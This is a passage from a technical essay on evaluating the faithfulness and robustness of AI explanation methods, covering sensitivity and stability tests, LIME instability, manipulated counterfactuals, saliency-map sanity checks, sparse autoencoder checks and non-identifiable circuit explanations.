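where e(x) is the embeddings of the whole text, y is the model's original prediction, and δ is a change that is zero everywhere except at the tokens in r. The size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries. If a tiny δ is enough to change the prediction, the explanation has found tokens on which the model is easy to move, so a *low* value counts as good.

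An exact calculation is intractable, so Yin and colleagues approximate the minimum with projected gradient descent (PGD). They fix a maximum size for δ and repeatedly nudge the embeddings in the direction that lowers the model's score for y, pulling them back whenever the total change exceeds the maximum. If 100 such steps change the prediction, they try a smaller maximum; otherwise, they try a larger one. They repeat this for the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of tokens and combine the results into one number. A better search might find a smaller change that alters the prediction, so the estimate can be too high but not too low.

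Sensitivity can assign importance to words that deletion misses. Suppose a model labels a review positive even though it contains "hate". Deleting "hate" barely changes the prediction, but pushing the word's embedding in a more negative direction might reverse the prediction. One drawback is that the altered embedding usually won't correspond to any real word.

Sensitivity doesn't measure the robustness of an *explanation*, even though it appears in a paper about robustness. It depends only on which tokens the explanation picked and how easily small changes to those tokens change the model's output. Two explanations that pick the same tokens get the same score, even if one of them would pick entirely different tokens after a synonym swap. Sensitivity is closer to comprehensiveness, except that it changes the tokens slightly instead of deleting them. *Visualizing token importance for black-box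 language models* (2025) likewise defines a token's sensitivity by how far the model's outputs shift when the token changes slightly.

### Stability

*Stability* does measure the explanation's own robustness. Write m(x) for the ranking of the words in x by importance, and s(x) for the model's score for its original prediction. The aim is to find the altered text x̃ that solves

maximize D(m(x), m(x̃)) subject to |s(x) − s(x̃)| ≤ τ, with at most k words replaced by synonyms.

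D is the difference between the two rankings. Yin and colleagues allow four replacements, and set τ at 0.1 for one of their models and 0.2 for the other. Trying every combination of synonyms would take far too long, so they use a greedy search, which makes the best available move at each step and never goes back:

1. Rank the words of the original text with the explanation method under test.
2. Collect synonyms for each word. These are its nearest neighbours in a standard set of word embeddings, after a filter has removed antonyms.
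3. Take the most important word, try its synonyms, and keep the one that changes the ranking most.
4. Go on to the next most important word, and stop after four replacements or once the model's score has moved by more than τ.
5. Compare the first and last rankings using Spearman's rank correlation.

Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For n words it is

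ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places each word has moved. In a text of five words, swapping the top two gives 0.9. If the top word drops to the bottom and the others each move up one place, Σd² is 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ is 0.

The attacks on images needed an explanation with a usable gradient. The synonym search only needs the rankings, so it also works on methods such as LIME.

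### Explanations made by gradient search

Yin and colleagues also designed new explanation methods based on the search they used for sensitivity. Starting from the original embeddings e₀, they take 50 steps of the form

eⱼ = P(eⱼ₋₁ − α∇s(eⱼ₋₁)).

Here ∇s is the gradient of the model's score, α is the step size, and P moves the result back within the allowed distance of e₀ if it has gone too far. All the word embeddings in the sentence change at once, and the prediction doesn't have to change. A word's importance is how far its embedding moves. This method is called VaPGD, for "vanilla" PGD. A variant, PGDInp, takes the dot product of that movement and the original embedding, so a word's score can be negative. With a single step, VaPGD reduces to the older method of using the length of the gradient, and PGDInp reduces to the gradient times the input. Another method, Certify, uses proven bounds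 on the model's output instead of a search.

The extra steps help where the gradient is almost zero, because it may be larger a few steps away. On the text "A very funny movie.", gradient times input gave every word nearly the same score, while PGDInp picked out "funny". *Noiser* (2025) takes a similar approach with large language models, adding noise to the embeddings that is too small to change the prediction and deriving each token's importance from how robust the model is to that noise.

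### The experiment

Yin and colleagues tested nine explanation methods and a random ranking on two classifiers: BERT, a transformer, and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network like those in the attention dispute. They used 200 test texts from each of three datasets, which contain short film-review sentences (SST-2), longer reviews (Yelp), and news articles (AGNews), and averaged the results over three training seeds. The table shows most of the methods on BERT. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the path from a blank input to the real one.

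| Method | SST-2: comprehensiveness (high is good) | SST-2: sensitivity (low is good) | SST-2: stability (high is good) | Yelp: comprehensiveness | Yelp: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.562** | 0.626 | 0.458 | **0.511** | 0.002 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.480 | 0.662 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.417 | 0.793 |
| Gradient length | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.273 | 0.798 |
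| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.336 | 0.240 | 0.559 |
| PGDInp | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.605 | 0.275 | 0.628 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | **0.542** | **0.853** | 0.285 | **0.832** |
| Random ranking | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 | 0.166 | −0.254 |

The criteria rank the methods differently. On Yelp, LIME has the best comprehensiveness, but its rankings before and after the synonym search are unrelated. VaPGD is the most stable method, but its comprehensiveness on SST-2 is slightly closer to the random ranking's than to LIME's. Yin and colleagues conclude that people should choose a method according to the notion of faithfulness that suits their purpose.

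Deletion also causes trouble outside classification. Yin and colleagues also explained a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the parser has to decide whether "with" belongs to "saw" or to "cat", and changing "a telescope" to "a tail" should change its answer. On 100 ambiguous sentences, LIME and occlusion did best on comprehensiveness, and VaPGD did best on sensitivity. Deleting words changed the rest of the parse more than small changes to the embeddings did. The similarity between the parses before and after was about 0.8 for deletion and 0.95 for the embedding changes. They didn't measure stability on this task.

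### How much the results support

VaPGD's success on sensitivity is not very surprising, because the test and the method both use PGD to find where the model's output is easiest to change. Ju and colleagues had found the same pattern in deletion tests, where each method did best on the test that resembled it. Stability is a fairer test, since a synonym search doesn't look much like VaPGD. On SST-2, the old gradient-length method scored 0.850 for stability and VaPGD scored 0.853, so VaPGD's 50 steps added almost nothing. Gradient times input starts from the same gradient as the gradient-length method but scored 0.336, so the way a method turns a gradient into a score mattered far more. Yin and colleagues suspect that positive and negative terms cancel in the dot product, which would leave scores too close together to rank reliably.

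The conflict between comprehensiveness and stability also depends on the model. For the BiLSTM on news articles, integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness (0.657) and matched VaPGD's stability (0.815). VaPGD's comprehensiveness was 0.113, not far above the 0.062 of a random ranking.

LIME's very low stability on Yelp may come largely from its own randomness. It relies on randomly altered copies of the text, so it can give two different rankings for the same text. A search that keeps the worst ranking will select the ones that happen to score lowest, which is presumably why the random rankings score below zero and not around it. LIME's stability on BERT also falls as the texts get longer: 0.458 for SST-2 (19 words on average), 0.115 for news (36) and 0.002 for Yelp (120). The BiLSTM results fall in the same order. Longer texts give LIME more scores to estimate, and Spearman's correlation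 depends on the order of the many unimportant words as well as the few that matter. Running LIME twice on each unaltered text would have shown how much of the instability was due to synonyms.

The synonyms were often poor. In one news story, the search replaced "General Motors" with "comprehensive motors" and "billion" with "trillion". The model's score didn't change, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.317. In a Yelp review, workers "willing to help" became "loan to help". A change in the explanation is partly justified when the text no longer makes sense. Two of the published examples for BERT also moved the model's score by 0.12 and 0.15, above the stated limit of 0.1, perhaps because the search stops only after a replacement has crossed that limit.

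Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a low stability score may be caused by the model rather than the explanation. They hold the model's score nearly constant, but a model can reach the same score in different ways.

### A search that finds nothing

Poor synonyms make explanations look less stable than they are. A weak search has the opposite effect because it can miss a damaging neighbour. The greedy search, for example, would pass over a replacement that has little effect by itself, even though it might have a large effect in combination with another.

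Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, measured how much a greedy search can miss. They attacked LIME with a similar greedy search and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, recombines the best ones and mutates the results. On descriptions of medical symptoms, an attack succeeded if it cut the similarity between the explanations to 30% or less. By one measure of similarity, the greedy search succeeded on 9% of texts and the genetic algorithm on 45%. On short Twitter posts, the figures were 0% and 24% by another measure.

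These percentages come from about 20 texts per dataset. The genetic algorithm took much longer than the greedy search and did slightly worse in some of the other comparisons. But a different search raised the figure from zero to 24%, so the zero does not show that the explanations are stable. Only a proof that covers every permitted change could rule out a similar text with a very different explanation.

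### Comparing two explanations

The similarity measure used to compare explanations can matter even more than the search. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) attacked LIME using nine such measures. On the medical texts, with the threshold again at 30%, the attack's success rate was 100% by a measure they call Kendall's and 0% by a weighted Jaccard index. The Jaccard index is the share of words that the two lists have in common, and the weighted version gives more weight to important words. With the threshold at 50%, the success rate was 98% by the plain Jaccard index and 2% by the weighted one.

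In an example from Burger and colleagues, a patient complains of heartburn, and the attack changes "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" stays at the top of the explanation, but "eat" and "choking" change places and "puked" replaces "vomit". The explanations before and after the attack are 90% similar by the weighted Jaccard index and 10% similar by the Kendall measure. Their Kendall measure counts the positions at which the two explanations have different words, unlike the Kendall's τ that Jain and Wallace used. Inserting one new word at the top would therefore make every position differ.

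They conclude that the Kendall measure was mostly measuring LIME's own randomness, and that some earlier findings of instability may be exaggerated. They address this by giving partial credit for synonyms, so that "puked" in place of "vomit" no longer counts as a completely new reason. This seems right for a person reading the explanation, who would hardly notice the difference.

### Newer measures for language models

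A classifier gives one label, but a chatbot produces a long text from a prompt that may include instructions, documents and earlier conversation. Researchers have therefore adapted the older measures, usually by trying a few predetermined changes rather than searching for the worst one.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add random noise to the embeddings several times and report how much each token's importance varies:

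(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_T) / T,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of token i's score and T is the number of tokens. Confusingly, they call this "sensitivity", although it is much closer to what Yin and colleagues call stability. Like the Lipschitz ratio, it depends on the scale of the scores, and the definition doesn't require the model's output to stay the same. Their second measure avoids the problem of scale. They rewrite an active sentence in the passive, match up the words and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

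They also varied temperature and other settings that control how a model picks each word from its probabilities. On Llama 3.1 70B, the quality scores of their own method's explanations changed by less than 1%, compared with 2.1 to 3.4% for nine other methods. These scores are averages, so individual explanations could change a good deal without affecting them. Their method did best on all three measures, but they designed the method and the tests together.

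*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a less convincing measure, the Explanation Stability Score, which is the average similarity between the SHAP scores of *different* texts with the same label. Two reviews can be positive for different reasons, one for the acting and the other for the jokes, and a good explanation method ought to give them different explanations. Sakib and colleagues describe the score as a proxy for consistent behaviour by the model, and note that it also picks up noise from SHAP.

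When the right answer is labelled, a researcher can check whether a method still finds it after the input is paraphrased. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) does this for conversations in which a chatbot eventually gives an unsafe reply. The explanation has to identify the turns that led to the failure. Rewording each user message lowered the F1 score for finding the right turns from 61.9 to 46.9, but lowered the score for finding the right passages only from 91.4 to 88.0. The explanation of a conversation can therefore look fragile or fairly robust depending on whether turns or passages are scored. Because this test only measures agreement with the labels, it wouldn't detect a method that switched from one wrong turn to another.

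Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, gave GPT-2 questions with passages of text, then duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt. They scored an explanation only when the model's answer stayed the same. On 20 questions, a method that removes one part at a time gave the most stable rankings of the parts, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Attention scored 0.68, and their own method, which credits a part only for information that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply, scored 0.31.

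They argue that the high score is misleading. In a representative case, the removal method gave 92% of the credit to the question itself, because the model can't answer a question it hasn't seen. That ranking is stable, but it doesn't show which passage the model used. The warning is sound, but the case for their own method is weak. In a second test, its results were identical to those of simple removal. In theory, if a passage appears twice, their method also gives neither copy any credit, even if the model relied on the content, which is the same error that came from deleting "great" and "love" one at a time.

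A ranking can also change because the model has changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measures how often two neighbouring words swap order of importance, as judged by attention, between versions of a model. Across five ordinary training runs on SST-2, 14.5% of pairs were unstable. Adding random noise to a model's parameters instead made 88% unstable. The noise was roughly 20 times as large as the changes made by training, so the two figures mostly reflect how different the models were.

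## Is a robust explanation faithful, and an unstable one unfaithful?

An unstable explanation can be faithful and a robust one unfaithful, because a stability score measures how much an explanation changed but not how much it should have changed. Robustness can still be evidence of faithfulness, but the strength of that evidence depends largely on whether the methods that agree tend to make the same mistakes.

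### How wrong an unstable explanation must be

Suppose we could write down a model's true reasoning in the same form as an explanation, as a list of importance scores. For two similar inputs, call the true lists r and r′ and the explanations φ and φ′. Measure distance in any way that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. One detour from φ to φ′ goes through r and r′, so

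distance(φ, φ′) ≤ distance(φ, r) + distance(r, r′) + distance(r′, φ′).

The left side is how far the explanation moved, which we can call D. On the right, the middle term is how far the reasoning moved, and the other two terms are the errors of the two explanations. If the reasoning moved by at most d, the errors must add up to at least D − d. At least one of the explanations is therefore wrong by at least

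(D − d)/2.

If D is 0.8 and d is 0.1, the errors total at least 0.7, so at least one of them is 0.35 or more. We can't tell from the formula which explanation has the larger error.

Applying the formula requires knowing d. The prediction assumption, that a model reasons similarly when its inputs and outputs are similar, assumes that d is small. If the reasoning also changed by 0.8, the formula gives zero and both explanations could be perfectly faithful.

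When we explain the same input twice, we know that d is 0, because the network performs the same computation both times. If the two explanations differ by 0.8, at least one of them is off by 0.4 or more. So LIME is at fault when it gives two different rankings for one unaltered text. A ranking that changes after a synonym swap, as in the stability test of Yin and colleagues, may not be a fault, because the swap may also have changed the network's computation.

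The derivation also makes the strong assumption that we can compare reasoning and explanations on one scale. We would first have to define "true importance". If it means the effect of deleting each word, we can measure it directly and don't need a stability test. If we leave it undefined, neither d nor the errors have a value. And some explanations aren't estimates of the whole list. For our first loan applicant, one run of a counterfactual algorithm might return "find a guarantor" and another "change your income and debt". Both answers are true, even though they are far apart on any sensible scale.

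### When the explanation ought to change

A second hypothetical bank gives every applicant one mark for income and one for debt, and uses the lower mark as the score. An applicant with 6.0 for income and 6.1 for debt scores 6.0. Only her income mark limits her score, so a faithful explanation gives income an importance of 1 and debt 0. Another applicant, with 6.1 for income and 6.0 for debt, also scores 6.0, but the faithful explanation for him gives income 0 and debt 1.

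These applicants are almost identical and get the same score, so most stability tests would treat them as neighbours. If we measure distance as half the sum of the absolute differences, the explanation moves by 1, the maximum. The reasoning also moves by 1, so the formula gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A stability test would give the explanation the worst possible mark even though it is perfectly faithful.

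When a small change moves an applicant from approval to refusal, we can tell from the changed verdict that the explanation may need to change too. The second bank's boundary is between two rules inside the model, so requiring the output to stay the same doesn't reveal it. Neural networks can have a great many such boundaries. A common design consists of linear pieces joined at sharp edges, and the gradient can jump whenever the input crosses from one piece to the next.

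### Manipulated counterfactuals

Instability can also be a sign of manipulation. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed how a dishonest bank could exploit instability. They trained models on which a counterfactual search finds a large change if it starts from an applicant's real record, but a much smaller one if it starts a short step away. The bank could secretly add this step for men only, in their example by adding half a year to a male applicant's age. An auditor who ran the search on the real records would find that men and women needed equally large changes.

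The trick works on algorithms that improve a candidate gradually, because the model's owner can shape the model so that the search from the real record gets stuck far from it. On data about violent crime in American communities, one such algorithm found an average change of 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. With the secret step, the average for the others fell to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. This manipulated model was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. In seven other combinations of algorithm and dataset, the reduction was between 1.8-fold and 4.5-fold.

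Each of the auditor's explanations described a change that would reverse the decision. But Slack and colleagues measured the smaller change from the real record too, so it was also available. The explanations were therefore faithful about what would be enough to reverse the decision, but not about the smallest change that would do so, which is what the algorithm is supposed to find.

An auditor could have caught this by trying nearby starting points. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point, the advantage shrank to 1.2-fold, although the model in that test was only 75.3% accurate. Using fewer features or a smaller model also made manipulation harder. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed a method that fixes the possible new values in advance, so there is no gradual search to manipulate. But a bank may not need to tamper with its model, because Hinns and colleagues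 showed that it can often hide an awkward counterfactual by reporting a different one.

### Explanations that never change

The triangle inequality also applies in the other direction. If the reasoning moved by d and the explanation moved by only D, one of the explanations is wrong by at least (d − D)/2. An explanation can therefore be too stable. A method that always gives the same answer has a D of 0, so it is wrong by at least d/2 in at least one case. At the second bank, a method that always gives income and debt 0.5 each would be wrong by 0.5 for both applicants. Since it would give that answer for any bank, we also learn nothing from it about this one.

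Some popular explanation methods turned out to come close to ignoring the model they were meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. They noticed that several produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network answered "bird", however the network reached that answer.

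Their first test replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output end. By the last step, nothing the network had learned remained, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely. Maps based on the plain gradient did change, as did those from GradCAM, which shows the regions that mattered at a late layer. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map throughout, as did a combination of Guided Backprop and GradCAM.

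The maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, still looked like the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately, a change that a person looking at the maps would probably have missed.

The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. A network can learn such labels only by memorizing them, and each one did so until it got more than 95% of its training examples right. Guided Backprop's map for a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, even though the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

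### Did the sanity checks go too far?

A method fails such a test only if the network's reasoning changed while the explanation stayed the same, so d in the notation above must be large. Two replies argued that Adebayo and colleagues had taken this change in reasoning for granted.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network may therefore respond to the digit too, in which case similar maps for the random and trained networks could both be correct. So they built tasks where the maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this test, highlighting both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

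Yona and Greenfeld presented example maps instead of measuring similarity. Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging by eye, but in this case the right answer was known. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it. They worry that a fair version of the test may be too easy, because both methods they tried passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with using the test to rank methods. Maps score higher the more they change, and pure noise changes the most, so a method that produced random dots would get an excellent score. Binder and colleagues suggest that this is partly why gradient maps, which are noisy, had scored so well.

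They also showed that a faithful map *should* partly survive when only the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't make it affect the output. In their experiment, lakes, grass and skin stayed unimportant after they randomized every layer above the twelfth. In a network with connections that carry information around a layer, randomizing a single late layer left the scores for 1,000 possible labels clearly correlated with the original scores.

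The two kinds of test even favoured different methods. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backprop did considerably better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the sanity check. The method that had seemed insensitive to the model was therefore better at predicting how the model would respond, at least to that intervention. Sanity checks are good at detecting a method whose explanations don't depend on the model at all, but much less good at determining which of two methods is more faithful.

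### Random networks and newer methods

Researchers now apply the same idea to explanations of language models. Several of these tests examine the dictionaries of "concepts" that sparse autoencoders produce. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the resulting concepts had interpretability scores similar to those of concepts from trained models. If meaningful-looking concepts appear even when a model has learned nothing, finding them is weak evidence of what a trained model has learned.

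*SAEBench* (2025) offers a partial defence. It made the same comparison for Pythia-1B, a small language model. The autoencoders for the trained version did much better on most tests that used labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The autoencoders for the random version did better on one test of whether researchers could selectively disrupt a chosen concept.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. If high scores come from learning the right dictionary, these partly random versions should score poorly.

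| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of internal activity reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying for causal faithfulness, because that test involves an intervention. However, the "partly random" version that came closest to the original on interpretability still allowed a good deal of learning. Each concept's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, so it could still have a similarity of 0.6 to an entirely learned direction.

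A second experiment is harder to dismiss because it used artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the data's variation but found only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth found 43%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many results like these. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for how many there were. The paper reports a similar effect in a language model with random weights. A simple probe could still use the model's internal states to predict, to some extent, whether each of 300 film-review sentences was positive.

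The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomized copies of the network as well. Twenty copies can be enough, because the real network's result would beat all 20 by chance with a probability of only 1/21, or just under 5%. This guards against mistaking an effect of the network's design for something it learned, which repeating the analysis on the real network alone cannot do.

### Agreement between methods

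Schuster and Boge distinguish *explanation method robustness*, which is consistency within one method, from *explanatory robustness*, which is agreement between different methods with the same purpose. They want each method to pass their test on similar and different cases first. The methods that pass must then agree with one another. The order matters because agreement between individually erratic methods could be a fluke.

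They allow some exceptions to the rule about different cases, since two unlike inputs can deserve the same explanation. They allow none for similar cases, and the second bank shows that they should. Their definition lets the analyst choose how to measure similarity, so one could count the two applicants as dissimilar, but that would require knowing how the model reasons.

The idea that agreement between methods is valuable predates work on explaining AI models. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) discussed models that all contained false simplifications, and suggested studying each problem with several models that simplified it in different ways and trusting the conclusions they shared: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three models predicted that species in an uncertain environment would come to tolerate a wider range of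 conditions. The first two represented the environment differently but both ignored genetics, so Levins added a third that included it.

The important word is "independent". Suppose two explanation methods each try to pick the most important of five tokens. Each is right with probability 0.7, and its errors are spread evenly over the other four tokens, at 0.075 each. If their errors are independent,

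probability that both are right = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

probability that both pick the same wrong token = 4 × 0.075 × 0.075 = 0.0225.

When the methods agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.49/(0.49 + 0.0225), or about 0.96. If they share every error, they always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.7.

Most real pairs of methods presumably fall between full independence and exact copying. We can model this by supposing that the second method copies the first in some fraction of cases and is independent of it in the rest.

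| Cases in which the second method copies the first | How often the methods agree | Probability of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 76% | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.70 |

As these methods agree more often, their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. But we can't infer the amount of copying from the rate of agreement. Two independent methods that were each right 87% of the time would also agree in 76% of cases, and their agreement would be right more than 99% of the time. An analyst who knew only the 76% agreement rate couldn't tell this situation from the one in the third row.

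The assumption that errors are spread evenly was also generous. If every error falls on the same plausible but wrong token, two independent methods will both pick it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the probability that they are right when they agree is only 0.84.

### How independent are the methods?

Repeating one method with new random numbers is close to the bottom row of the table. It exposes errors caused by chance in the sampling, but not the method's systematic errors, which recur every time. Methods with different names can also be very similar. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a common type of network and under certain conditions, DeepLift and ε-LRP give the same result as gradient times input. Agreement among these three would then count as only one result. LIME and leave-one-out do different calculations, but both usually delete words, and the strange text this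 produces could distort both results.

*Robustness and Independent Evidence*, a philosophical paper, distinguishes two kinds of independence that are relevant here. Two lines of evidence can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. The paper argues that the first kind of independence, as usually understood, isn't enough to justify an argument from robustness.

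Evolutionary biology provides a sobering example. By the late 1970s, twelve mathematical models had examined whether natural selection between groups could be important, and almost all implied that it rarely would be. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that selection between groups could overpower selection between individuals. When Wade went back to the models, he found that they drew on the same five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Some of the modellers had even been sympathetic to group selection.

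Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens agreement as evidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the independence required by one leading defence of model-based robustness is unattainable. Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts that criticism but replies that agreement can still raise our confidence without full independence, and that we need to show the false assumptions are independent only if we want *high* confidence. The table supports this reply. With 50% copying, agreement still raises the probability of being right from 0.70 to 0.79, though that is well below 0.96.

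This is a problem for Lee and colleagues, who hope that insights shared by different robust explanations will reveal what a model is doing. They say little about whether the methods would fail independently, and without knowing that, we can't tell whether our confidence in the shared insights should be 0.79 or 0.96.

### Ruling out artefacts

Defenders of robustness can reasonably reply that it can rule out an artefact (a result produced by the method instead of the model) even where it can't confirm a cause. A reviewer of Robert Hudson's book *Seeing Things*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises the argument that if a result were merely an artefact of one process, an independent process would be very unlikely to produce it too. Hudson doubts that we can get the independence this needs. But to rule out one particular artefact, two methods only have to differ in the respect we suspect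 of producing it.

On Schupbach's account of robustness, a further test is valuable if it can eliminate a rival explanation of the earlier results. Suppose LIME ranks "waste" as the most important word in a film review. We think there is a 50% chance that the ranking is correct, a 20% chance that it comes from LIME's random sampling, a 20% chance that it comes from the odd text left by deletion, and a 10% chance that it comes from something we haven't thought of. (These numbers are invented.) We run LIME again with new random numbers, and "waste" stays on top. If that eliminates only the sampling explanation, the chance that the ranking is correct rises to 50/80, or about 63%. Next we replace words instead of deleting them, and "waste" still comes first. If that eliminates the deletion explanation too, the chance rises to 50/60, or about 83%.

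Repeating these two tests won't raise it further, because they don't address the remaining 10%. A different test, such as running the analysis on a randomized network, might. This seems a better use of robustness than collecting as many agreeing methods as possible, though Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's approach also has limits.

No number of such tests can rule out *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit all the measurements equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates this problem from random error. More data and better statistics reduce random error, but they can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same measurements. Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty, that several distinct features can appear to influence one behaviour, with no principled way to find the true cause. The neuron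 that might mean "doctor" or "male" is an example. The *Dead Salmons* paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and looking for an intervention for which they predict different results.

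## Do explanations of a model's inner workings survive a second analysis?

Often they don't. Two analysts can study the same behaviour in the same model with the same software and find circuits that have few connections in common. The analysts may also disagree about whether the behaviour arises early or late in the model. Both circuits could still be faithful, because they might be partial descriptions of the same computation.

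### Two routes to an explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, distinguish two strategies. An analyst can first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what each part does, or first propose an algorithm and then search the network for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The earlier test of the network that adds three numbers used the second strategy, since it began with the idea of a subtotal.

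To find a circuit, researchers usually treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward networks in each layer, and the edges carry each component's output to later components. One common graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. ACDC, an automated method, tests them one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries with the value from an altered prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's output barely changes. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all the edges from gradients. It then keeps those with the largest effects.

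For the algorithm-first route, the standard score is *interchange intervention accuracy*. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but overwrite one of its variables with the value that variable has on the source. Then run the network on the base, and overwrite the corresponding neurons with their values on the source. The score is

number of (base, source) pairs where the two outputs match / number of all pairs.

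In the adding example, the swap that should give 14 counts as a match if the network outputs 14. A score of 1 means the network and the algorithm give the same output after every swap of that variable. With large models, researchers can only try a random sample of pairs.

The analyst also has to choose how to read a variable's value from the neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. A perfect score therefore means little unless the analyst restricts the translation. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which amounts to an assumption about how models store information.

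### Tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets these criteria. They call two explanations *incompatible* if both account for the same behaviour using the same strategy, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This is a looser standard than requiring the two to predict different outcomes for the same intervention.

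Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it is small enough to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron. On average, 535.8 assignments per circuit were consistent with the neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

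These numbers are less alarming given how the explanations differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Half label a certain neuron NAND (true unless both inputs are 1), and the other half label it NOR (true only if both are 0). The listed thresholds show that the neuron's activity is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. Whether it counts as NAND or NOR therefore depends on where the analyst draws the line between "true" and "false". Both labels simplify the neuron, which is closer to a counter.

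Two other interpretations differ only at the output neuron, which takes input from neurons P and Q. The output is "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in the other. These gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen for any of the four possible inputs. But someone could force both neurons to 0 and see what the network does. The two interpretations therefore contradict each other in the stricter sense, and this intervention could decide between them. The search for gates didn't include this intervention, since it only checked whether each gate was consistent with activity on ordinary inputs.

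The number of explanations increased quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

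Training a network to compute several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. A network that must use its neurons for several tasks presumably has fewer ways to do each one. This gives some hope that language models, which do many tasks, also have fewer explanations.

### New data and new settings

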